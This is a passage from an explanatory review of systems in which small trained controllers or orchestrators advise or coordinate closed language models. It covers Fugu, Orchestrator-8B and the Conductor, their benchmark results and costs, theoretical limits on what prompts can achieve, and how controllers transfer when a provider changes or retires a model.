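One weakness of these comparisons is that most of the workers' scores come from their providers or from public leaderboards. For SWE-Bench Pro, Sakana AI ran its own models in a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and used the providers' figures for the others. Providers may use scaffolds that suit their models better, so the comparison may understate Fugu-Ultra's lead. Other differences could favour Fugu. For LiveCodeBench, Sakana AI changed the testing program so that it no longer rejected valid solutions that read their input in a certain way. For SciCode, it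 updated software libraries for the same reason. Both changes are reasonable, but the workers' scores came from leaderboards run by other organisations, which may not have made the same changes. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where Sakana AI ran the workers itself, Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points.

Sakana AI also tested every system on some longer tasks under the same conditions. In AutoResearch, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model by changing the code, running an experiment and keeping the changes that help. Each system ran 123 experiments and repeated the process three times with different random seeds. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of text, so lower is better. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. This difference of 0.0007 is much smaller than the standard deviation between Fugu-Ultra's own runs, which was 0.0019.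 Two of the three single models also varied less between runs than Fugu-Ultra did.

The margin was wider on a more unusual task, in which the models wrote programs to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters whose characters are scattered over the page. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, and the best single model's scored 0.642 using the same search procedure. The basic Fugu scored 0.473. The test covered only 25 pages, so it is better evidence about this task than about orchestration in general.

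At launch, Sakana AI said Fugu-Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two stronger models that Fugu couldn't call. *fugu blends models task by task*, a news summary on a DeepLearning.AI site, places Fugu-Ultra just behind Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro. No outside group appears to have rerun the whole set of benchmarks. Repeating the comparison properly would require access to Fugu and the same versions of the worker models, at the same settings.

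Fugu has changed since then. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, version 2.0 of Fugu-Ultra was best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks. One of the five is an internal benchmark based on the company's programming work. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are not among the workers, and the company says the system doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. Comparing the team with outside models helps customers choose what to buy, but measuring how much the orchestrator adds would require comparing the team with its own workers.

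### An orchestrator that takes cost into account

NVIDIA has released Orchestrator-8B, a model that users can download, run and train further. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained it from a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and describe the method in *ToolOrchestra*. Orchestrator-8B works on a task for up to 50 turns. At each turn it reasons about the task and calls a tool, which can be a web search, a code interpreter or another language model. It can call GPT-5 for a hard step and a small maths model for an easy one.

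The reward combines accuracy, cost, speed and the user's preferences about tools. For each attempt at a task, the training program records whether the answer was correct, how much the attempt cost, how long it took and how often it used each tool. It then rescales each of these quantities from 0 for the worst attempt in the group to 1 for the best, treating lower cost and shorter time as better. For tools, more calls count as higher. The user's preferences supply a weight between 0 and 1 for each quantity. The reward for a correct answer is

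reward = sum over all quantities of weight × rescaled value.

A wrong answer earns 0, however cheap it was.

Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. One attempt is correct and costs 10 cents, another is correct and costs 30 cents, and a third is wrong and costs 5 cents. On the cost scale, the three attempts get 0.8, 0 and 1. Their rewards are 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 for the cheaper correct answer, 1 for the expensive one and 0 for the wrong one. If all the attempts are correct, accuracy doesn't distinguish them, so the program leaves it out, and training on that group teaches the orchestrator only to save money.

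The preferences can also cover privacy. In an example from Su and colleagues, a company employee has confidential files and wants to avoid sending data to outside APIs. The weights are 1 for local search and for two open models the company can run itself, and 0 for everything else. This rewards the orchestrator for using the local tools more often, but a weight of 0 doesn't penalise a call to an outside model. A user with a strict privacy rule would therefore do better to remove the outside models from the list of tools.

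Su and colleagues tested the orchestrator on the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on FRAMES, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The "basic tools" in the table are search, a code interpreter and task-specific functions, such as one that looks up a flight. The cost is an average over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES only.

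| Set-up | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Untrained Qwen, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Untrained Qwen, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

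The main claim is that Orchestrator-8B beats GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, 37.1 to 35.1. In that comparison, GPT-5 had only basic tools, while the orchestrator could also call other models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 did much worse when given the same full set of tools, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 with basic tools is therefore the stronger baseline, and the fairer one for a user choosing between the two systems.

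Most of the gain came from access to other models, which raised the untrained Qwen model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.7 to 30.6. Training added another 6.5 points. It had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds. The average number of GPT-5 calls per task fell from 6.0 before training to 1.6 after.

A separate calculation for τ²-Bench puts the cost at 10.3 cents for the orchestrator and 31.3 cents for GPT-5 with basic tools. The saving is again about two thirds, but the lead in accuracy is less certain. OpenAI reports a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, whereas Su and colleagues could reach only 77.7. They attribute the gap to differences in implementation. Orchestrator-8B's score of 80.2 is higher than their figure for GPT-5 but lower than OpenAI's.

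### What if one strong model gets the same budget?

A team usually makes several calls where a single model makes one. The Conductor's full-budget results, for example, compare workflows of up to five steps with single answers. Part of the Conductor's lead could come from the extra computation, which a single model might use just as well.

Nielsen and colleagues tested this with limited budgets by allowing single models either up to 20,000 tokens instead of 4,096, or five rounds in which to revise their answers. Across four benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 72.4. The best single model, Gemini with the larger token limit, averaged 67.6, and the best result with revision was GPT-5's 64.5. But the researchers left the models' private reasoning at its minimum, which was 128 tokens for Gemini, and the higher token limit raised GPT-5's average only from 63.7 to 64.0. The experiment therefore shows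 that the team beat single models that were allowed longer answers or repeated revision, but not how it would compare with one model that used the same number of tokens to think.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared actual costs on MMLU. The Conductor scored 93.1 percent at 0.9 cents per question. GPT-5 scored 91.3 percent when it answered five times and the program took the most common answer, and 91.8 percent when it revised its answer. Both methods cost about 1.4 cents per question. However, GPT-5 alone reached 93.5 percent in the full-budget test, so more reasoning could close the accuracy gap. The paper doesn't give the cost of that result, so it's unclear which approach is the better value.

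Trinity's results also suggest that the number of calls matters. In a contest programming test without the token limit, GPT-5 alone solved 83.8 percent of the problems, while Trinity solved 82.3 percent with at most two turns and 86.3 percent with six. Xu and colleagues didn't give GPT-5 the same number of attempts. The earlier comparison, in which GPT-5 played every role, did use the same maximum number of turns, but again with minimal reasoning.

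Su and colleagues come closest to comparing models that can reason and use tools on an equal budget. They limited the systems to 10, 20, 50 or 100 turns and plotted their scores on Humanity's Last Exam against cost. At any given cost, Orchestrator-8B scored higher than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a large Qwen model. Equal spending does not mean equal computation, because a dollar buys far more tokens from a small model than from GPT-5. An orchestrator that gives easy steps to cheap models can therefore afford more steps, which is a real advantage for whoever is paying. But the test used models from 2025, and providers now sell both cheap and expensive models that reason for much longer. Whether a team still wins at equal cost depends on the current models' prices and on how often they fail on different questions from one another.

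## What can a controller add, and what can it not?

A controller can give a closed model information it lacks and help it make better use of abilities it already has. It can't change the closed model's weights, so the closed model must already be able to do whatever the advice asks of it. The gains from added information may last longer. Providers keep improving their models' general abilities, which could make help with those abilities unnecessary, but their training data don't contain the unwritten rules of a particular company.

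Two tests help show where a gain comes from. One is to sample the closed model many times without a controller. If some of the answers are right, the closed model already had the ability and the controller only made it more reliable. The other is to run the trained controller alone. If it does just as well as the two models together, the closed model contributed little. Few experiments report both tests.

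### Where the gains come from

A controller can most clearly add **information**. In the review-writing experiments, no closed model could have had the information that a simulated user called Alex wanted 1,000 words. The controller recommended three or four sentences for Alex's review of *Titanic* before training and 1,000 words afterward. Each score provided a little information about Alex's preference, and training stored it in the controller's weights. The closed model could already write a long review, so it gained no skill, but the pair could now match Alex's preference, which neither model could do before.

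**Clearer instructions** mostly bring out existing ability. The bug-fixing controller, for example, trained only on problems the closed model could already solve. Before training, it saved slightly more steps than afterward (the average was 13.7), but the share of bugs solved fell to 52.6 percent. Training restored the share to its original level and kept most of the saving, so the controller had apparently learned which shortcuts were safe.

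**Smaller steps** can do slightly more. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do a limited amount of computation before each token. Some problems are therefore too hard to answer at once but manageable if the model writes down intermediate results. One example is determining whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers can't do this for strings of every length without written steps. A controller that splits up a problem makes the closed model write such steps. Reasoning models already do this without help, so this gain has probably shrunk the most.

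**Checking** adds information if the controller has access to something the closed model doesn't, such as a test result. Otherwise it helps only when the controller detects errors that the closed model missed. Even a weaker model can do this, since spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. The closed model still has to be able to correct the mistake.

**Selection** does not improve any single answer. When selection lets a team beat its best member, all the right answers still come from the workers.

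Most experiments mix several of these sources. On GSM8K, for example, *ExecTune*'s strategies could have helped by clarifying the problem, splitting it up or doing much of the reasoning.

On Kalamang, advice recovered about 70 percent of the gain from direct training, which gives some idea of how much a closed model's user loses by not having the weights. This figure depends on when training stopped. Direct training improved the score quickly at first and then slowed down, while the advised pair improved steadily, so advice might have recovered a larger share with more training.

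Asawa and colleagues don't report how well the trained 3-billion-parameter model translates on its own. If it scored as well as the pair, the larger model would add nothing, and the 70 percent would mainly show that a smaller model learns less Kalamang than a larger one.

### ExecTune's theorem

Lingam and colleagues try to put a number on what a controller can achieve. They compare the pair with a teacher, a stronger and more expensive model working alone. Suppose a task has *H* steps, each with a reward between 0 and *R*. Let α be the executability of the controller's strategies, averaged over the strategies it writes and the situations the teacher would encounter. The theorem states that

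teacher's expected reward − pair's expected reward ≤ 2 × H × R × (1 − α).

For a task with one step, a reward between 0 and 1 and an executability of 0.9, the gap between the teacher and the pair is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the teacher solves 95 percent of problems, the pair must solve at least 75 percent. At an executability of 0.5 or below, the limit is at least 1, which is already the largest possible gap, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

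The theorem rests on a strong assumption: whenever the closed model executes a strategy well, it behaves exactly as the teacher would, with the same probability for every output. For a one-step task, this means that

pair's reward = α × teacher's reward + (1 − α) × reward from bad executions.

The gap is then (1 − α) times the difference between the teacher's reward and the reward from bad executions. That difference can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 0.1, half the theorem's bound. The extra factor of 2 probably comes from a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, which isn't needed here.

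For long tasks, the formula has the opposite problem and sets the limit on the gap too low. Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth 1, and the first bad step ends all further reward. A perfect teacher earns 10. With an executability of 0.9 at every step, the pair earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9. The gap is 4.1, but the theorem limits it to 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2. Because an early mistake can wipe out every later reward, a limit that holds for all tasks has to grow with roughly the square of the number of steps. This doesn't affect the experiments, which all have a single step.

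The assumption is also hard to reconcile with how Lingam and colleagues measure success. If a good execution is a program that passes its tests, good executions always pass, so they can match the teacher exactly only if the teacher always passes too. In that case, executability is just the pair's accuracy, and the theorem adds little. If the teacher sometimes fails and bad executions score zero, the assumption implies that the pair can never outperform the teacher. Yet on HumanEval the pair beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model in the comparison.

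A second theorem gives a minimum average success rate for the strategies used as training examples. If strategies must succeed in at least four of five trials to be accepted, and half of those proposed pass, the theorem guarantees only that accepted strategies succeed at least about 26 percent of the time on average. With 50 trials and the same 80 percent threshold, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 58 percent. Actual success rates are probably much higher, but a few trials aren't enough to guarantee that.

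The theorems give a sensible reason to train a controller to produce strategies that the closed model can carry out. They don't cover where good strategies come from. In *ExecTune*, they came from a much stronger model.

### Which outputs can a prompt produce?

Control theory studies how inputs can move a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to prompts. An output is *reachable* from a given text if adding some prompt to that text makes the model produce it. The reachable set contains all such outputs. Allowing longer prompts can enlarge this set but never shrink it.

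The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 40 billion weights. For short passages from Wikipedia, they searched for up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They succeeded at least 97 percent of the time when the target was the token that came next in the article, and at least 85 percent of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. When they chose targets at random from the full range of likelihoods, they succeeded 46 percent of the time with one of the 7-billion-weight models. Sometimes adding four or fewer tokens made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

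A few words can have a large effect on a model. But the search program was given the target token, and for all but the shortest prompts it used gradients, which no API provides. A controller has to write its advice without being given the right answer. In the extreme case, a prompt can contain the answer and ask the model to repeat it, so a reachable answer isn't necessarily one the model could find itself. The experiments also covered only one output token at a time. The percentages are lower limits, because a better search might have found prompts that this one missed.

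Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what prompts can do, but only for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If the existing text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of *k* tokens can bring it back. The correction a prompt can make grows at most in proportion to *k*. The theorem doesn't cover a whole language model, which stacks many such layers with other components between them.

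A successor from Apple studies whole conversations. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, choose a measurable property of the output, such as how formal a story is on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into bins. They run many conversations with different requests and record which bins the model reaches. To be confident at level 1 − δ that they have seen every one of *N* bins that comes up with a probability of at least *p*, they need at least

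log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

conversations, and no fewer than *N*. With ten bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, that makes 51 conversations. The method needs only the model's text, so it would work through an API, although the language models in the experiments were small open ones.

Even formality was hard to control. Each model had five turns to produce a story with the requested formality, and after a miss it received the score of its last attempt. Without examples, none of the three models could cover the full range. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. The models often overshot the target after feedback. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones covered more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random.

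Cheng and colleagues' guarantees apply only to the kinds of request they sampled, which came from fixed templates. A trained controller might find wording that produces outputs those requests did not. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that a model will do what a prompt asks, but they don't show how much better a good controller could do.

### Can a prompt teach a new task?

Getting a model to produce a given output once is easier than getting it to perform a whole task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) analyses the harder problem by treating a model as an ideal statistical predictor. In this view, the model learns a range of possible tasks in pretraining, and a prompt is evidence about which one it has been given.

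Researchers trained very small networks to predict coin flips, using coins with every possible bias. Showing such a network a series of flips with about 20 percent heads makes it predict later flips as if they came from a coin with that bias. But suppose each new series is equally likely to come from a coin with 20 percent heads or one with 80 percent. The best predictor gives both coins equal odds at first and settles on one after a few flips. Changing the network's weights produced this behaviour, but no series of example flips can, because a mixture of heads and tails only makes the network predict as if the coin were close to fair.

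A controller can sometimes avoid this limit, because it can write a different prompt for each coin if the input contains a clue about which one is in use. It can't avoid the other limit that Genewein and colleagues describe, which concerns tasks that require behaviour unlike anything the model learned in pretraining. As *Skill Neologisms* (2026) puts it informally, the weights must already contain the necessary circuits. But nobody can say exactly which tasks are new in this sense for a frontier model, because its pretraining covered so much and it can combine what it learned.

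Theoretical results on what prompts can do seem to conflict. *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt and enough written steps. The prompt contains a program in a simple language, and the transformer carries it out one instruction at a time. But *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot reproduce some sets of just two examples, however long the prompt is.

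The results are compatible because they concern different transformers. Qiu and colleagues designed theirs to run programs, with idealised attention and exact arithmetic, and showed that a prompt can supply a completely new procedure to a model that follows instructions perfectly. Trained models follow instructions imperfectly, and their errors add up over a long procedure. How much a controller can teach a closed model therefore depends on how reliably that model follows written instructions.

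Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits for ordinary text prompts:

- Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question. No known method can do it efficiently in every case, so a controller can only learn to write prompts that usually work.
- Short prompts have little effect on the average quality of very long answers, because their influence fades as the answer goes on.
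- Very long prompts drown out the question. The model eventually gives almost the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end with the same token.

The number of possible prompts also limits which answers a controller can get from the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts and 10¹⁰⁰ twenty-token answers. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to one answer, so for any given question ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁵⁰ of those answers. Nearly all of the missing answers are gibberish, so the limit is less severe than it sounds.

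Most of these proofs assume a single prompt for all questions in a task, so the last item in the list means something different when a controller gives advice for each input. The controller can get different answers by writing a different long prompt for each question. But if each prompt determines the answer regardless of the question, the answer comes from the controller, not the closed model. Something like this may have happened when the Kalamang controller wrote complete translations for the closed model to choose from.

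The limits also hold only for sufficiently long prompts or answers, and Yu and colleagues don't calculate the length at which the limits start to apply for any commercial model. They recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly proportional to the answer's, which is reasonable, but the theorems don't show that an ordinary prompt of a few thousand tokens is too long.

### Do the gains disappear as closed models improve?

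Asawa and colleagues trained a Qwen controller with 7 billion weights to help GPT-4o mini with MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. After 20 passes through the training data, the pair did no better than GPT-4o mini alone, allowing for chance. They argue that GPT-4o mini was already so well trained in maths that the controller could learn nothing useful to add.

A model can lack headroom in this sense without a perfect score. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, still got some of the problems wrong. But a correct answer in training shows only that one problem was solved. There may be no short lesson that carries over to the next problem, whereas there is one when the controller learns a user's preferred length or the grammar of Kalamang. To help with a new maths problem, the controller would have to be good at maths itself.

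Kalamang shows how a gain can shrink. The same controller, trained with GPT-4o mini, helped stronger models less:

| Closed model | Score alone | Score with the controller | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 alone did slightly better than GPT-4o mini with the controller. A controller trained with GPT-5 might have helped it more, since this one had learned to suit a weaker model. Still, the simplest explanation is that GPT-5 could already work out most of what the controller supplied, and a controller would presumably add even less to a current model.

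Private preferences don't follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o mini, yet it scored only 0.43 out of 1 for matching the simulated users' preferred review lengths without advice, and 0.84 with the controller trained for GPT-4o mini. A model can't learn from better general training that Alex likes long reviews. Nor can it learn a company's internal rules or the habits of a particular tax office that way, unless they appear in the training data.

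This is a good argument for supplying private information, but a weaker one for training a controller to supply it. Written rules can go straight into the prompt, and better models read long documents more reliably. A strong closed model might also infer unwritten rules from past examples. Asawa and colleagues tried a similar method, Profile-Augmented Generation, which writes a profile of each user based on sampled results. It barely helped, but the closed model was GPT-4o mini, so the experiment doesn't show whether a frontier model from late 2026 could work out five preferred lengths from a list of scored reviews, though that seems an easy task for one.

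Gains also remain on some public tasks. Better controller training still improved tool use by Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newer models in these experiments. As models improve, people give them longer and harder jobs, which leaves new room for improvement. A small controller can help with those jobs only if it can learn something about them that the closed model lacks. Help with general reasoning will therefore probably lose its value first, while knowledge of a particular user or workplace should remain useful for much longer. Such knowledge may even become more valuable as closed models improve, because they can do more with it.

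### Training the closed model to cooperate

So far, only the controller has been trained, but a provider could also train the closed model to work better with controllers. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (Choudhury et al., 2026) tests this idea on a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. Its "controllers" are fixed programs, not trained models, so "workflows" is a clearer name here. In one workflow, the model solves a problem, criticises its own solution and revises it. In another, it plays three debaters and then a judge.

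The researchers trained separate copies of the model with reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems from GSM8K. Some copies used a single workflow, while others switched among six. They then tested them all on the six training workflows, on three that mostly rearranged familiar roles, and on three with new roles. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Six training workflows | Three new arrangements | Three with new roles |
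|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 43.4 | 58.1 |
| Debate only | 55.4 | 55.8 | 69.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 71.0 | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| All six workflows, mixed | 73.5 | 70.3 | 75.7 |

Training on one workflow could make the model worse at others. The copy trained only to assign itself an expert role solved 44.0 percent of the problems in the self-criticism workflow, compared with 49.7 percent for the untrained model. Mixed training avoided this, but it beat plain step-by-step training by only 0.8 points on the workflows with new roles and by 0.6 to 1.6 points on MATH-500, which the model had not trained on.

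Much of the improvement over the untrained model may come from better formatting. With simple step-by-step reasoning, the untrained model solved only 17 percent of the problems, but it solved 58 percent in the workflows with new roles. A model that can solve 58 percent in a complicated procedure should solve more than 17 percent in a simple one. The workflows required answers in a strict data format, and training penalised formatting errors, so the untrained model probably lost many points because the program couldn't read its answers.

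The experiment suggests that a model trained with varied workflows handles unfamiliar ones somewhat better. It didn't include a trained controller, and the same model played every role, so the model never had to decide whether to follow advice from a weaker one, which is the skill a closed model would need most. Untrained controllers sometimes led closed models to abandon correct answers, and frontier models rarely requested advice when they had the option. Only a provider could work on both problems, by training its model with good and bad advisers and rewarding it only for the final result.

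## What does a controller cost, and does it survive a change of model?

Training a controller costs from a few hundred dollars to more than ten thousand. The cost depends mainly on the price of the closed model, which has to do the task again for every piece of advice the controller tries. Developers can save most of it by training with a cheap closed model, then switching to a better one. The controller usually still helps after the switch, but often less than before.

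### The training bill

Asawa and colleagues give an example with 200 training inputs, 20 passes and eight pieces of advice per input in each pass. That makes 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls to the closed model. They estimated that using a frontier model would cost thousands of dollars, more than they could afford.

Long tasks need far more calls. The bug-fixing controller trained on 56 bugs for 30 passes, with eight attempts per bug in each pass, for a total of 13,440 attempts. At about 15 steps per attempt, that is roughly 200,000 calls. This was the team's most expensive experiment, and they used Gemini for it because they had credits to spend.

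The Conductor, which writes workflows for a team of models, had a training run of similar size. Nielsen and colleagues trained it for 200 rounds. In each round, it wrote 64 workflows for each of four questions, for a total of 51,200 workflows. At about three steps per workflow, training would have taken roughly 150,000 calls to the worker models. This is an estimate, because the average length probably changed during training and badly formatted workflows led to no calls.

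The table shows the cost of both runs at current rates, assuming 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call. The prices come from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and from the vendor Yotta Labs (2026) for GPT-6 Luna.

| Closed model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 32,000 calls | 150,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $2,240 | $10,500 |
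| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,792 | $8,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $448 | $2,100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $22 | $105 |

Output length affects the cost most. Reasoning counts as output, and Astra always reasons. If it used 10,000 output tokens per call, the smaller run would cost about $16,600. Nielsen and colleagues reduced their costs by setting the workers' reasoning to the minimum. Under the same limits, the finished Conductor's calls cost an average of 2.4 cents per question. At that rate, the 51,200 training workflows would have cost about $1,200 at 2025 prices.

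The small model also needs hardware. Asawa and colleagues used a machine with eight H100 GPUs (NVIDIA's data-centre chips), and Nielsen and colleagues used two. Neither group reported how long training took. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a full day would cost $576 for eight GPUs and $144 for two. The GPUs therefore cost much more than the API calls with a model as cheap as Luna, but much less with a frontier model.

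Some controllers need less training data than researchers gave them. The household-chores controller built by Li and colleagues completed 127 of 134 tasks when trained on a quarter of the data, and 128 when trained on all of it. Other kinds of work may be less repetitive and require more of the data.

### What each use costs

Under the same assumptions, a call to Astra costs 7 cents, and 200 tokens of advice add only 0.2 cents. The three-step form costs about 15 cents because it makes two calls, and the second also includes the first attempt and the advice.

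In long tasks, most of the money goes on input, because an agent's program resends the whole conversation at every step. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites data from the company Vantage in which input tokens account for about 85 percent of a typical session's cost. Providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed and cached. For Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, so a history of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents with the discount and 80 cents without it.

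A controller keeps this discount if it adds advice at the end of the conversation, but loses it if it rewrites the history. If a controller cuts the 100,000 tokens to 7,000, sending the rewritten history costs 5.6 cents, almost three times as much as sending the long history unchanged. The shorter history then saves nearly 2 cents per step, so the rewrite pays for itself after about two further steps. A controller that rewrites everything at every step never recovers the extra cost.

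The controller also causes a delay. At 100 tokens per second, it takes two seconds to write 200 tokens of advice, and the closed model can't start until the advice is ready. Mane found a tenfold difference in speed between three ways of running the same model on the same machine, so a poor set-up could turn two seconds into twenty. A twenty-second delay hardly matters if the closed model then runs for ten minutes, but it would be annoying in a chat.

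A controller can save money if it makes a cheaper closed model good enough to replace a more expensive one. Replacing Astra with Sol saves 5.6 cents per call in this example. Training with Sol costs $448 for the calls and perhaps $576 for a day on eight GPUs, which the user recovers after about 18,000 calls. Running the controller on one GPU rented around the clock costs another $2,160 a month at the assumed price, and it takes about 39,000 calls a month to save that much. Someone with only a few thousand calls a month would do better to share a GPU or pay for Astra.

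These sums leave out the developer's time, and a week of an engineer's work could easily cost more than all the training calls to Sol. The figures in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) also leave out this time. Nambiar adapted the instructions for a banking benchmark to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

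An orchestrator's cost depends largely on how many workers it uses per question. Nielsen and colleagues compared three systems that used the same workers under the same limits. RouterDC, which picks one model per question, cost 0.6 cents and averaged 52.4 percent on four benchmarks. Mixture-of-Agents, which asks every worker and has one model combine the answers, cost 4.9 cents and averaged 62.1 percent. The Conductor averaged 72.4 percent, the highest of the three, and cost 2.4 cents, about half as much as Mixture-of-Agents but four times as much as RouterDC.

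### Moving a controller to another closed model

Asawa and colleagues trained their controllers with cheap models and tested them with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models. Gains on reasoning tasks were mixed, large on taxes but very small on Kalamang. Learned preferences transferred more reliably. On three preference tasks, the controllers earned between 94 and nearly 100 percent of the possible reward with GPT-4o mini, the model used in training, and between 85 and 100 percent with GPT-5. The reward fell on the tasks involving review length and the style of maths solutions.

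The bug-fixing controller also worked with a model from another provider. Although trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps per bug to 7.1, and GPT-5 solved about the same share of bugs. The controller saved 4.7 steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 took far fewer steps to begin with.

Li and colleagues took a controller trained with GPT-4o mini to summarise people's records and used it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, without further training. Gemini's accuracy at predicting a viewer's film tags was 36.8 percent without a controller, 50.4 percent with the trained controller and 50.5 percent with an untrained one. The summaries of the viewer's records therefore helped Gemini, but training the controller did not improve its accuracy on this task any further.

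Subtracting the untrained controller's result from the trained one's shows how much of the training transferred:

| Benefit of training the controller | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (percentage points) | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| News categories (percentage points) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Film tags (percentage points) | 3.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
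| Product ratings (reduction in error, stars) | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Headlines (increase in word overlap) | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

Most of the benefit disappeared on the first three tasks, and more than half disappeared on headlines. The benefit grew on product ratings, possibly because a summary such as "this customer nearly always gives five stars" is useful to any model.

Advice in plain language transfers between models when it contains a fact or an instruction that any capable model can use. For example, GPT-4o mini and Claude can both follow "Write a 1,000-word review". But the controller's reward depends only on what one closed model does, so training also favours wording that compensates for that model's tendencies.

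The advice to write 8 to 10 words for the simulated user who wanted ten may be one example. If GPT-4o mini tends to write slightly more than it is told to, that advice produces the right length. A model that followed the instruction exactly might write nine words and earn a reward of 0.91 instead of 1. Strategies suited to one model's abilities have the same problem, because another model may fail at a step the first could carry out.

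Training a second controller directly with the new model would show how much of the benefit is lost because the advice doesn't suit that model. Asawa and colleagues expect direct training to work better than transfer, but they didn't try it with a frontier model.

### When a provider changes or retires a model

A controller is still usable after its closed model is withdrawn, but it has to work with a successor. By October 2025, Anthropic had marked Claude 3 Opus and one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as deprecated, meaning it planned to withdraw them. Developers can prepare for an announced retirement, but an update under the same name is harder to notice because the program keeps running and the answers get only slightly worse. Mane describes such "silent quality drift" in a local model, where the only symptom was that reviewers sent more work back.

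To check whether the controller still helps, the user can keep some inputs with known answers and run them with and without the controller whenever the closed model changes. For 200 inputs, this takes 400 calls, or about $28 with Astra under the earlier assumptions. If the closed model now does better alone, the user can switch the controller off. If the controller still helps but less than before, the user has to decide whether retraining it is worthwhile.

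Price cuts can also remove the reason for having a controller. According to Yotta Labs, OpenAI released Sol and Luna in September 2026 at half the price of the models they replaced. Anthropic cut its price by 20 percent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A controller that saves money by making a cheap model good enough to use in place of a better one saves less each time the better model's price falls.

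Orchestrators depend even more on particular models. The Conductor refers to its workers by number, and it learned during training what each one does well. It rarely used the open models because the closed ones were much stronger, so Nielsen and colleagues briefly trained it further, giving it a random selection of the seven workers for each question. They then tested it with only the closed models and with only the open ones.

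With the closed models, the Conductor did as well as before. With the open models, it scored almost 10 percent higher than Claude Sonnet 4 under the same limits, even without Claude on the team. This is good evidence that an orchestrator can still work when some workers become unavailable. It is weaker evidence that an orchestrator can use new workers, because every model in the test had also been in the training pool. To use a newly released model well, the Conductor would need to learn the model's strengths from a description or more training.

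### Training the small model to do the whole task

A user who can train a small model might not need the closed one. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to control simulated robots by writing short programs. The programs call ready-made functions, such as those for finding an object or picking it up. They trained the model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

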